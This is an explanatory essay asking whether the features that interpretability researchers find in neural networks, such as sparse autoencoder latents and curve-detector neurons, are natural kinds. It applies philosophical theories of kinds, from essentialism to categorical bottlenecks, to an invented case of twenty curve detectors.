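# Are neural network features natural kinds?

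## What do "feature" and "natural kind" mean?

Researchers in interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internals. They usually begin by dividing the network into meaningful parts called features, such as one for curved edges in a picture and another for dogs' heads. In philosophy, a natural kind is a grouping that reflects how things are and not only the interests of the people doing the grouping. Uranium-238 is a standard example, but the collection of plants with pink flowers is not a natural kind. Asking whether network features are natural kinds therefore means asking whether researchers discover the divisions between features or create them.

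### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network passes its input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a series of layers made up of neurons. A neuron is a hidden unit that outputs a single number, called its activation, for each input. To compute its activation, the neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights (which are set by training), adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The activation of a layer is the list of its neurons' activations.

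If a layer has 500 neurons, its activation is a list of 500 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in 500-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another. Each axis is also a direction, and corresponds to a single neuron. When researchers say that a network "has a cat feature", they often mean that the activation extends far along a particular direction when the input contains a cat and hardly at all when it does not.

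Some, but not all, of these directions are individual neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They generated images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible, and these showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle look shared by cats and cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network very hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

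The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues had seen something similar in InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

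Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover all five through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

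Geometry shows why rarity matters. Suppose all the arrows have length one and only one feature is active. The false signal it produces for another feature is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. For opposite arrows the cosine is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the overlap causes no error. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so each neighbour appears about a third active unless the network subtracts a threshold. This interference is tolerable only if features seldom occur together. It is much easier to limit in larger spaces. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

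None of this proves that large networks work the same way. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which findings from their toy models would generalise to real networks, and in 2026 researchers reopened the question of how much real neurons mix features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is real, inspecting neurons one at a time will miss most features, so researchers have to search for directions instead. Elhage and colleagues treat this search as factoring a table of numbers. Recording a layer's m neurons on d inputs gives a table H with d rows and m columns. The goal is to find two tables, A (d by n) and B (n by m), whose product approximates H, where A is mostly zeros. The n rows of B are the candidate directions, and each row of A lists which directions are active on one input and how strongly.

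A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a solution of this form. In its standard version it has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x, a list of m numbers, and turns it into a list f of n numbers:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a table of learned weights and b a list of learned offsets. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, which is an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation:

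x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a sum of directions, weighted by how active their latents are, plus a constant c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with latent activity and so pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Researchers usually fix the length of D's columns, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and scaling up D to compensate. They also choose λ, the weight of the penalty, and n, the dictionary size, which is normally larger than m.

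A latent may or may not correspond to a feature of the network. The two are easy to confuse because researchers label latents with words like "cat" and then talk about the cat feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Position*, arguing that training an SAE yields a sparse set of directions that keeps reconstruction error low on the training data, but does not show that it is the only such set.

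### Three definitions of "feature"

So far, the word "feature" has been explained through examples, which don't settle what a latent would have to match. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define the word, and considered three definitions.

One definition is that a feature is any function of the input. *Zoom In* gives a similar definition in its glossary, where a feature is a function that assigns a number to each input. This definition is clear but far too broad. The brightness of the top left pixel multiplied by the number of cats in the image is a function of the input, and nobody expects to learn anything by looking for it in a network.

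A second possibility is that a feature is an interpretable property, one that people can understand. But a network might pick up on something real that people do not yet understand. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If it relied on a chemical structure unknown to chemists, it would be odd to say that the structure only became a feature when a chemist recognised it.

Elhage and colleagues define a feature, roughly, as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in one vision model after another above some minimum size. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is "slightly circular", and add in a footnote that many features may remain in superposition however large a network grows. Any *particular* feature should eventually get its own neuron, provided some features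 matter more than others, but this may require a network much larger than any that exists. So the definition works for features that researchers have already seen in neurons of their own, but it offers little help with the much more common case of features they only suspect or observe in superposition.

While rejecting the first definition, they say that cat and car seem to be features, while cat+car and cat−car seem to be mixtures of features. That remark matters more here than any of the three definitions.

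Almost everyone will agree. It is surprisingly hard to say why. Write *cat* for a number that measures how much cat there is in a picture, and *car* likewise. From these one can build the sum and the difference. But one can just as well start from the sum and the difference and build cat:

cat = ½[(cat + car) + (cat − car)]

The two descriptions carry the same information. Geometry alone does not favour either, since the sum and the difference are directions in the same space. In some parts of a network, the choice of axes makes no difference. Elhage and colleagues point out that you can change the axes of a word embedding (the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word) with an invertible transformation, reverse the change in the next set of weights, and end up with an identical model.

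An SAE's penalty does favour one description over another. Take cat and car directions of length one, at right angles, and a picture containing a cat and no car. A dictionary with separate cat and car latents reconstructs the activation with one latent at strength 1, so the penalty (leaving out λ) is 1. A dictionary with unit-length latents along the sum and the difference needs both, at about 0.71 each, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the separate latents are favoured because their penalty is lower. Now suppose that every cat in the training pictures sits beside an equally prominent car. The separate latents then have a penalty of 2, while the single sum latent has a penalty of about 1.41, so the penalty favours the mixture. The preference for cat over cat+car therefore depends both on the choice of penalty and on the fact that cats and cars mostly appear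 apart in the world, or at least in the training pictures.

The field still has not settled on a definition of "feature". Joshi and colleagues use the word for any subspace of a representation, meaning any line, plane or higher-dimensional slice through the origin, and leave it to further evidence whether a given subspace is meaningful. Cat+car counts as a feature under that definition, so the intuition that something is wrong with it needs support from something other than the definition.

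### Joints, kinds and grue

Philosophers have long tried to capture the same intuition. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (265e), Socrates is sorting kinds of madness, including love, when he recommends dividing things into classes at their natural joints and warns against hacking through a part like a bad carver. People still say that a good classification carves nature at its joints, meaning the real divisions between kinds. The remark about cat and car amounts to a claim that there is a joint between them, without a theory of what joints are.

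The image of carving nature at its joints can also be used to argue against natural kinds. Khalidi, in *Natural Kinds* (2023), illustrates the sceptic's case with American and British diagrams of beef cuts, which divide the same cow differently. *Plato's joints*, an essay on the anatomy behind the metaphor, goes further and argues that neither butchery nor biology supplies a single natural division of the body into skeletal parts. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that all cuts are equally good, since a cut through the middle of the thigh bone misses the joints on any diagram.

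The word "natural" is also misleading. Khalidi notes that it has many opposites, including supernatural, artificial and social, but that philosophers mostly use it to mean the opposite of arbitrary or conventional. So the fact that people built neural networks does not settle whether their parts fall into natural kinds.

The modern discussion starts with John Stuart Mill. *John Stuart Mill on Taxonomy and Natural Kinds* (Magnus 2015) explains that Mill never used the phrase "natural kind" and wrote instead of Kinds, with a capital. Mill held that people can make a class out of any property they like, such as whiteness, but that white things have nothing in common except being white and whatever follows from that. He still considered the difference between white and black things real. Phosphorus is a Kind because its samples share an indefinite number of further properties, and chemists keep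 finding more. A chemist who tests one sample of phosphorus and expects the next to behave the same way is relying on phosphorus being a Kind.

In 1887 M. H. Towry objected to Mill that nature contains neither the class of white things nor the class of horses, and that people made both. This is conventionalism, the view that classifiers draw the boundaries of categories rather than finding them in the world. Magnus defends Mill using the class of things that are either phosphorus or sandwiches. If there were no difference in the world between that class and phosphorus, a chemist would have as much reason to generalise about one as about the other, which is evidently not the case. Something is wrong with the class of phosphorus or sandwiches, and cat+car has a similar problem.

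Nelson Goodman showed, in the twentieth century, how hard it is to say what. Pick a future moment, such as midnight at the start of 2030. Call a thing *grue* if someone has examined it before then and it is green, or if nobody has examined it before then and it is blue. Now suppose that jewellers have examined a thousand emeralds, all of them green. Each of the thousand is also grue, by definition. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both have a thousand confirming cases and no exceptions. They disagree about the first emerald to come under a jeweller's lens in 2030. The green hypothesis predicts that it will be green and the grue hypothesis that it will be blue. (No emerald changes colour in this story. The two hypotheses disagree about emeralds that nobody has looked at yet.)

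Any sensible person would bet on green. Goodman calls "green" projectible, meaning that its observed members are a good guide to its unobserved ones, and says "grue" is not, but this names the difference without explaining it. He also showed that "green" can be made to look as gerrymandered as "grue", which has a date in its definition. Something is *bleen* if someone has examined it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody has and it is green. A person who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before 2030 and bleen", and then "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Cat and car are related to their sum and difference in the same way. Each pair can be defined from the other, so the form of a definition cannot show which pair is basic.

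According to Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Goodman concluded that the only advantage "green" has over "grue" is entrenchment, meaning that people have long used "green" to classify and predict. For all anyone knows, this long use could be a historical accident.

W. V. Quine replied in 1969 that evolution shaped people's inherited sense of which things resemble each other. Ancestors who grouped things in ways that helped them predict, for example, which fruit was safe to eat tended to survive, and their descendants see green things as alike but not grue things. On this view, some categories come naturally to people because they proved projectible in the past, which gives people some reason to trust them.

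But Buckner stresses that Quine's justification was practical and open to defeat, and that Quine did not show that categories which strike people as unnatural must fail to project. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually outgrow the inborn sense of similarity. This matters in practice for neural networks. Researchers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no change, and a network will label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner reports experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 in which networks trained only on such doctored images went on to classify ordinary new photographs well. The patterns those networks had learned were therefore projectible in ordinary photographs, even though human eyes had not evolved to notice them. This counts against the natural assumption that doctored images mislead networks through mere noise. Buckner leaves open whether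 such patterns are real properties that people cannot see or artefacts of the method, comparable to lens flare in a photograph. Either way, how natural a feature looks to a researcher is only weak evidence of whether it is a kind.

Interpretability researchers were using the language of kinds well before anyone worked out what it would commit them to. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call features "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and compare their claims to Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about the cell. They also suggest that analogous features form across different models and tasks, which they call universality. If the strongest form of universality were true, they write, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" to observe and catalogue across models. The comparison is bold, because the periodic table is philosophers' favourite example of a classification that people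 discovered. But it is conditional, and quoting the phrase without the "if" makes it sound like a result. They describe their evidence for universality as anecdotal. When the same researchers sorted the first 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1 into families, they suspected that some of the families were real but regarded many others as categories of convenience.

When researchers divide a trained network into features, are they following differences that already exist, in the network or in the world its training data came from, or drawing lines that suit their own purposes and tools? What evidence would distinguish these two possibilities?

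## What would a feature have to be like to count as a natural kind?

Mill's chemist can expect the next sample of phosphorus to behave like the last one, but has no such reason to generalise about a group that combines phosphorus with unrelated things. Theories of natural kinds try to explain that difference. Each gives a condition that a group must meet to count as a natural kind, and researchers can turn most of these conditions into measurements on a neural network.

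The theories all start from the idea that kinds are projectible. Khalidi defines this in terms of pairs of properties, so that a category P is projectible relative to a property Q if one can legitimately infer "this is Q" from "this is P". Knowing that something is beryllium lets one infer that it melts at 1,560 kelvin, whereas knowing that it has a mass of one kilogram lets one infer only trivial things, such as that its mass is less than two kilograms. The theories disagree about what makes the properties of a kind "sticky", so that finding some of them is a good sign of the rest.

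### Twenty curve detectors

It helps to have one case to try all the theories on. Suppose that researchers train twenty image networks, which differ in size, design and seed (the random starting point of training). In each network they find a neuron that seems to detect curves. All twenty neurons have the same four properties:

1. The neuron responds strongly to photographs that contain an upward-facing curve.
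2. It also responds to a line drawing of the same curve.
3. Its response fades steadily as someone rotates the curve.
4. When researchers force its activation to zero, the network becomes worse at recognising wheels, balls and other round things.

The wiring differs between networks. In fifteen of them, the neuron adds up the outputs of earlier neurons that detect short straight lines at points along an arc. In the other five, it uses earlier neurons that detect a difference in brightness between the inside and outside of the curve.

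This case is invented, and real curve detectors may be more or less uniform than these. It is useful because the twenty neurons behave alike but work differently, and the theories differ on whether behavior or mechanism matters. Does "curve detector" name one natural kind here, two, or none?

A good theory of natural kinds also has to exclude some classes. One example is the class of neurons whose number in their layer ends in 7. The numbering is arbitrary, so knowing that a neuron is number 407 doesn't help anyone predict what it does. All five theories exclude this class, so none of them counts every class as a natural kind.

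### A shared essence

Essentialism became the dominant theory in the 1970s through the work of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, traces it to an argument about names. Kripke pointed out that people can refer to Aristotle even if they are badly wrong about what he did, so the name can't simply mean "whoever fits most of the descriptions people associate with it". Kripke and Putnam extended this argument to kinds. When people talk about water, they mean the stuff with the underlying structure H₂O, whether or not they know that structure. The structure is the essence of water, and it explains the properties that people notice.

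Khalidi lists four conditions that essentialists often place on essential properties, though not every essentialist accepts all of them:

- They are necessary and sufficient for belonging to the kind.
- They belong to the kind in every possible world in which it exists.
- They are intrinsic, meaning that they do not consist in relations to other things.
- They are microstructural.

Electrons fit well. Everything with a certain mass, charge and spin is an electron, and nothing else is.

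In a network, the obvious candidate for microstructure is the weights. One could look for a pattern in the incoming weights that all twenty neurons have and no other neuron has. But a weight only multiplies the output of some earlier neuron, so a neuron with the same weights attached to different earlier neurons will detect something else. Being a curve detector is therefore not an intrinsic property of a neuron. An essentialist could reply that the essence belongs to the whole circuit, from the pixels up. In that case there are at least two kinds of curve detector, one for each wiring. There may be as many as twenty, because separate training runs practically never end with identical weights, and a strict essence must be exactly the same in every member of the kind.

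The condition about possible worlds is even harder to apply. Khalidi asks what could count as evidence for it. A physicist who wonders what would happen if protons had negative charge might equally be imagining a different particle. Researchers can change one weight in a curve detector and observe the effect, but they can't determine by measurement whether the result is an altered curve detector or a member of another kind.

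The main objection to essentialism is that it excludes most of science. No set of intrinsic properties belongs to all fruit flies of one species and to nothing else, yet biologists generalise about species all the time. Some essentialists accept this. Brian Ellis denied that species are natural kinds, and T. E. Wilkerson held that the true kinds in biology are often much narrower than species and may have only one member. Slater, in *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds*, defends Wilkerson up to a point, because Wilkerson was not asking biologists to change their classifications. But the position would be of little use in interpretability, because if every curve detector is the only member of its kind, researchers can't use that kind to learn about any other neuron.

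### Properties held together by a mechanism

Richard Boyd proposed a looser theory in the late 1980s. On his account, a natural kind is a homeostatic property cluster, which is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property has to be present in every member. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* uses multiple sclerosis as its main example. In this disease, immune cells destroy the insulation around nerve fibres, which disrupts the signals the fibres carry. That one process explains why patients tend to have vision loss, lesions on brain scans, a good response to drugs that dampen the immune system, and disability that worsens over time. A patient may lack one of these and still have the disease.

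To apply this to curve detectors, researchers would first check whether neurons with some of the four properties tend to have the others. They would then look for the circuit responsible and disable it. If the theory fits, all four properties should weaken together, and disabling an equal number of unrelated weights should weaken them much less. If the response to photographs disappeared but the response to line drawings survived, the two would have separate causes and the cluster would be less unified than it looked.

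Training gave all twenty networks a curve detector, but the same training run also produces dog detectors, so training can't be the mechanism that sets curve detectors apart. De Canson distinguishes the historical cause of a disease from its underlying cause, and training is like a historical cause. Smoking, for example, can lead to lung cancer in one person and coronary heart disease in another, and these are different diseases because different processes sustain them. Training might still explain why separate networks end up with similar neurons. Boyd counted shared selection pressures among the mechanisms that keep the members of a species alike, and one could treat the pressures of training in the same way.

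The most serious problem for Boyd's theory, at least for network features, is that different mechanisms can produce the same cluster. Khalidi's example is sex in animals, which depends mainly on chromosomes in humans but on temperature in many reptiles. If members of a kind must share a mechanism, then "female" is not one kind, and neither is "curve detector", even though none of the four tests distinguishes the two sorts of curve detector.

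A defender can answer by describing the mechanism more abstractly, since both wirings combine evidence of an edge from several points along an arc. Doctors do something similar when they treat multiple sclerosis as one disease for some purposes and as several subtypes for others. But the number of kinds then depends partly on how someone chooses to describe the mechanism, as Carl Craver has objected. De Canson replies that the choice is limited, because no description gives multiple sclerosis and cardiovascular disease a single mechanism that nothing else shares.

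Craver also raised a regress problem, which Slater takes up. If two neurons are of the same kind when the same kind of mechanism produces their properties, we need to say what makes two mechanisms the same kind. If the answer is that they have the same kinds of parts, we need an account of those kinds too, and so on. Slater doubts that the regress ends anywhere helpful in biology. In an image network, it does end. The parts of a curve circuit are simpler detectors, whose parts are simpler still, and after a finite number of layers we reach pixels, which we can identify without a theory of kinds. At every layer, though, someone still has to decide how similar two wirings must be to count as the same.

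### Stability without a mechanism

Slater accepts Boyd's view that kinds are clusters of properties, but rejects his requirement that a mechanism hold each cluster together. A mechanism is not enough to make a cluster reliable. The thermostat in Slater's guest room is a homeostatic mechanism, but if its wiring keeps cutting out, the guests will still be cold. A mechanism is not always necessary either, since some clusters persist simply because nothing breaks them up. Prediction depends on the cluster being stable, whatever makes it so.

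The stability he has in mind is "cliquish". Suppose Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim are a clique of friends. If you see the first three at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there too, but you can't tell how long they will stay. Similarly, the properties of a kind form a clique if some of them reliably indicate the rest, even if individual things easily gain and lose those properties.

Let C be the whole cluster, where having C means having a good many of its properties, and let C₁, C₂ and so on be smaller selections from it. In terms of probability, the condition is roughly that for many of these selections

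Pr(C | C₁), Pr(C | C₂), … are all high,

and that they would still have been high if circumstances had been different. Not every difference counts. Slater borrows an example from Marc Lange, who mentions a generalisation that people of entirely Native American ancestry have blood type O or A. This is an accident of history, and slightly different weather twelve thousand years ago might have made it false. But an emergency doctor can rely on it, because nothing that might happen in the hospital would change it.

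This is the easiest of the five conditions to test. Researchers could train new networks, pick out the neurons with properties 1 and 3, and predict that they will also have properties 2 and 4. If 90 out of 100 such neurons do, compared with 3 out of 100 neurons in general, the category projects well. The comparison is essential because almost any category would seem to predict a property that most neurons have. The researchers should then vary the seed, the training images and the size of the network to see whether the figure stays near 90.

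Predictions that are true almost by definition are also weak tests, like predicting that an object that weighs one kilogram weighs less than two. A photograph and a drawing of a curve have a lot in common, so it isn't very surprising if a neuron responds to both. The neuron's effect on recognising wheels is a better test.

On this theory the twenty curve detectors form one kind. Their wiring doesn't matter as long as the four properties keep turning up together.

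Critics worry that stability with nothing to explain it is just luck. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a fair roulette wheel that lands on red fifty times in a row. Nobody should conclude from this that it will land on red again. But Slater can agree, because the run was not stable in his sense. It would probably have ended if the croupier had spun the wheel a little harder.

Olivier Lemeire's objection, which Khalidi cites, is harder to answer. Lemeire argues that clustering may be enough for prediction but not for explanation. One could know that curve detectors respond to curves, and that silencing them harms the recognition of wheels, without knowing that the second is true *because of* the first. Slater grants that scientists often learn that a cluster is stable by finding a mechanism, but he denies that mechanisms belong in the definition of a kind. This defends the definition,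 but anyone who wants to use kinds to explain things will still need causes.

Slater's theory is also less realist than Boyd hoped his own would be. The field of research determines how high the probabilities must be and which changes of circumstance matter, so a cluster can be a kind for one field and not for another. Slater replies that people still cannot define kinds into existence, because once a field has set its standards, the world determines whether a cluster meets them.

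### Nodes in causal networks

Khalidi still requires the properties of a kind to be causally connected, but the connection doesn't have to be a mechanism. It can also be a simple chain, a loop or a shared history. He describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks", where a causal network is a diagram of causes and effects, not a neural network. A node is a property, or a small group of properties, that causes many others, and the same arrangement recurs in many places. Boyd's clusters are one special case of such kinds.

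This allows for functional kinds, whose members do the same job in different ways. Some thermostats use a strip of two metals and others use an electrical sensor, but all switch the heating on and off according to the temperature, which is enough to make them a kind. By the same reasoning, the twenty curve detectors are one kind, perhaps with two narrower kinds inside it.

The natural test for a node is intervention, which means changing an activation on purpose to see what the network does. Researchers could raise the neuron's activation when there is no curve, lower it when there is one, and record what changes in later layers and in the output. A curve detector is a good candidate for a node if the intervention has many effects and these are much the same in all twenty networks.

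Causal and stable clusters can include different properties. Suppose every curve detector also responds faintly to green, later neurons don't use this response, and removing it changes nothing else. The faint response is a reliable sign of a curve detector, so it could belong to Slater's stable cluster. Khalidi would include it only if it were causally connected to the other properties, for example by a common origin in training.

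The usual objection is that this lets in far too many kinds, since almost everything causes something. Khalidi is not much troubled by this, because there may be a great many real kinds, and properties with only one regular effect seem to be rare anyway. But the objection is more pressing for neural networks, where researchers can push the activation along any direction and will usually see some change in the output. Pushing along cat+car, for example, will have effects too. To the extent that later layers respond in proportion, those effects are the effects of cat plus the effects of car, but the effects of cat are equally the effects of cat+car minus the effects of car. So the fact that an intervention does something is poor evidence that its target is a kind.

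A better way to separate cat from cat+car is to compare how well each predicts the network's behaviour. In ordinary pictures, either a cat or a car can activate the sum, and what the network does next depends on which it was, so the sum predicts behaviour less well than cat does. This seems right, but it assumes that we describe the behaviour in terms such as "labels the picture a cat". Someone who described the outputs, like the features, as sums and differences could restore the symmetry.

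Khalidi concedes that grue might cluster as neatly as green if one adjusted enough other properties to match, and he suspects that this challenge has no satisfactory answer. The other theories have the same gap, because they explain which properties belong together but assume a list of legitimate properties to start from.

### Categories that serve many aims

The last theory, from Franklin-Hall's *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (2014), starts from a problem for realists, who hold that the facts about which groups are natural kinds do not depend on us. Most philosophers look to science to find out what the natural kinds are, but scientific categories partly reflect what scientists want to explain. Ecologists divide animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists divide them by descent. Robin Hendry has suggested that if early chemists had cared more about the speed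 of reactions, they might have classified the elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. If people's interests shape the categories but not the kinds, any match between the two begins to look like luck.

Franklin-Hall sees no reason to expect that scientists with the wrong interests would eventually fail and correct themselves, as a realist might hope. Scientists with peculiar interests could succeed by their own standards.

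Her solution is openly anti-realist. She takes natural kinds to be the categories that serve both actual inquirers and most "neighbouring" inquirers, meaning possible inquirers whose aims and mental capacities differ somewhat from ours. She calls these categories bottlenecks because inquirers with many different aims converge on them. Only epistemic aims, such as prediction and explanation, count. Otherwise, someone whose only aim was to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium would create a natural kind.

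Bottlenecks still depend a good deal on what the world is like. They exist because properties cluster and because some things help explain many others. Nerve cells, for example, help explain very different behaviour in snails and seals, so biologists with different interests would all want a category for them.

One could test for a bottleneck by giving the same twenty networks to groups with different goals. One group might try to predict which photographs the networks will mislabel, another to explain how they recognise wheels, and a third to compare them with animal vision. The groups should also differ in how many categories they can handle, to stand in for differences in mental capacity. A group that studies behaviour will want a single category, "curve detector". A group that wants to predict the effect of editing particular weights will want two, because its predictions depend on the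 wiring. Curve detectors count as one kind if the single category serves most of the groups well, even if it isn't the best choice for every group.

This test also excludes categories that survive through habit. Franklin-Hall compares them to the QWERTY keyboard, which suits people who learned to type on it. Feature labels would fail the test in this way if everyone used them only because one laboratory had published them first, since inquirers who had started with other labels would do just as well.

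Franklin-Hall accepts that people set the threshold for who counts as a neighbour. She argues that this dependence on us is remote, because a change in our interests will seldom alter which categories suit a wide range of interests. The dependence also removes the element of luck, because we can find out what the natural kinds are partly by finding out what we are committed to. Slater objects that accounts like this cover more of science only by giving up what realists wanted, which was for scientific categories to be about divisions in the world.

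The dispute matters less in practice than one might expect. If inquirers with very different aims all arrive at the category "curve detector", a realist can take their agreement as evidence of a real division in the network, while for Franklin-Hall the category's usefulness to them all is what makes it a kind. But a realist, unlike Franklin-Hall, can believe that a network contains real divisions that are of no use to anyone remotely like us.

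### Can an artefact have natural kinds?

People choose a network's architecture, its training images and often its labels. If they had chosen differently, there might have been no curve detectors. Some will conclude from this that the parts of a network cannot be natural kinds, whatever their other properties.

This confuses two ways of depending on people. A thing can depend on people for its existence without depending on them for its properties. Franklin-Hall's example is particles that exist only because physicists produce them in colliders. It doesn't follow that the physicists decide which particles belong together. A realist needs the facts about which groups are kinds to be independent of minds, but the members' existence can depend on minds. The same is true of trained networks. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and nobody's opinion affects how strongly a neuron responds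 to a curve.

Money is a harder case, because coins would stop being money if everyone stopped accepting them as payment. Khalidi argues that even money is a good candidate for a real kind, because minds are part of the world and money has regular causes and effects. The case for curve detectors doesn't depend on this argument, because they would still detect curves if everyone forgot they existed.

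In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call interpretability a natural science whose objects are both artificial and formal. They say that networks are grown rather than built. People write the training procedure, but nobody writes the method the trained network uses to tell a wheel from a ball. Physicists usually start with things they can observe and look for the mathematics behind them, whereas interpretability researchers already have all the mathematics, including every weight, and have to do experiments to find out how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists also had to posit to explain what they could see.

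This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can't discover anything in an object that people made, but it doesn't show that what we discover will fall into kinds. We could also discover the exact path of a raindrop down a window, and that path may have no natural parts. A thing also doesn't have to be grown to belong to a kind. Engineers design every part of a thermostat, and thermostats are still a functional kind on Khalidi's theory.

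More worryingly, classification could change the networks themselves. The philosopher Ian Hacking described how people may behave differently once others have classified them. Khalidi adds that breeders' categories helped to create the domestic dog, which he treats as no less real for that. If developers started training networks so that their neurons matched researchers' existing labels, the matching neurons might well form real kinds. But finding them would no longer be evidence that networks divide in this way without such training.

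In one respect, artefacts are easier to study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can observe a network exactly, intervene on any part of it and repeat an experiment perfectly. Researchers can retrain a network from a new seed and check whether curve detectors appear again, whereas they can't rerun evolution to see whether horses would.

| Theory | Condition for a natural kind | What to measure in a network | Verdict on the twenty curve detectors |
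|---|---|---|---|
| Essentialism | All the members, and nothing else, share an intrinsic underlying property | Whether one pattern of weights, traced back to the pixels, occurs in every curve detector and in no other neuron | At least two kinds; twenty if the match has to be exact |
| Homeostatic property clusters | The properties tend to occur together because a mechanism keeps them together | How often the properties occur together, and whether disabling one circuit weakens them all | Two kinds, or one if a more abstract description covers both wirings |
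| Stable property clusters | Some of the properties reliably indicate the rest, and would still do so in other relevant circumstances | How well some properties predict the others in new networks, compared with neurons in general | One kind |
| Nodes in causal networks | The properties belong to a recurring pattern of causes and effects | Whether changing the neuron's activation has many effects, and similar ones in every network | One kind, perhaps with two narrower kinds inside it |
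| Categorical bottlenecks | The category serves most inquirers across a range of epistemic aims and capacities | How many groups with different goals and capacities do well with the category | One kind, if most groups can ignore the wiring |

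## Would the kind be in the world or in the network?

Even if the twenty curve detectors form a natural kind, it doesn't follow that curves do. The neurons might share a stable set of properties even if "curve" is just a loose name for shapes that look alike to people. Conversely, a network could reliably tell phosphorus from sulphur, which are natural kinds if anything is, without having a phosphorus detector. So someone who says that a network has found a natural kind could mean that it tracks a kind in the world, or that its internal states form a kind. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the other.

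### Content and vehicle

Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation, or what it is about, from its vehicle, or what carries that content. On a road map, the roads are the content and the lines of ink are the vehicle. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher who works on minds and brains, applies the distinction to neural networks. The content could be a dog's head or a curve, and the vehicle could be a neuron's activation or a direction in a layer.

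Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for things in the world and for things in the network. The essay points out that Olah and colleagues describe weights as connecting features, which puts features inside the network, but also discuss whether cats and cars share some subtle feature, which would have to be in the picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly mean properties of the input, but they also count curve detectors, which are in the network.

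Representations of a natural kind don't have to form a natural kind themselves. People can write "phosphorus" in chalk, print it in braille or say it aloud, and the chalk marks, raised dots and sounds have little in common except what they mean. The same could be true of twenty networks that recognise phosphorus from laboratory data, if each used thousands of weights in a different arrangement and had no separable part that recognised phosphorus.

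Features could also form a natural kind within networks even if what they represent is not a natural kind in the world. Twenty networks trained to label photographs of beef with the names of American cuts might each develop a sirloin neuron, and these neurons might be so similar in their responses and effects that they passed every test for a natural kind. But British butchers use "sirloin" for a different piece of the cow. Looking inside the networks could not show that the American cut follows a natural division in the animal, nor could dissecting cows show that the sirloin neurons form a kind.

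The two claims are easy to confuse because researchers usually name vehicles after their contents. Someone who sorts neurons into curve detectors and dog detectors is classifying them by what they respond to, and so applies to the network a division that comes from the world, or perhaps only from the English language.

### A model that draws animals

Even a latent with a clear content may not be a vehicle that the network uses. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, illustrates this with an imaginary model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers work out from the text which animal the user wants and describe it with fifty continuous variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those variables using purely geometric procedures, and no step in these layers depends on whether the animal is a giraffe.

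Suppose researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the later layers while people ask for all sorts of animals. Bushnaq expects it to produce latents for animals such as "giraffe" and "elephant", and with a larger dictionary perhaps "fat giraffe". The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the fifty variables have perpendicular directions of length one, and a giraffe sets each variable to 1. A dictionary with one latent for each variable then has a penalty of 50 for every giraffe. With a single giraffe latent, that latent has to activate at a strength of √50, so the penalty is only about 7. The penalty therefore favours latents for animals over latents for the variables, provided the dictionary has room for every animal in the data.

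The giraffe latent would seem successful, since it would be active only for giraffes, and giraffes are a natural kind on most theories. It would even pass a simple intervention test, because adding its direction to the activations for a horse would lengthen the neck and alter the coat. But this would work only because the direction mixes the variables that the later layers use. Changing those variables one at a time shows more clearly how the model works. If someone sets all fifty to suit a unicorn, the model draws a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. A researcher who thought the model chose from a list of known animals would not expect that.

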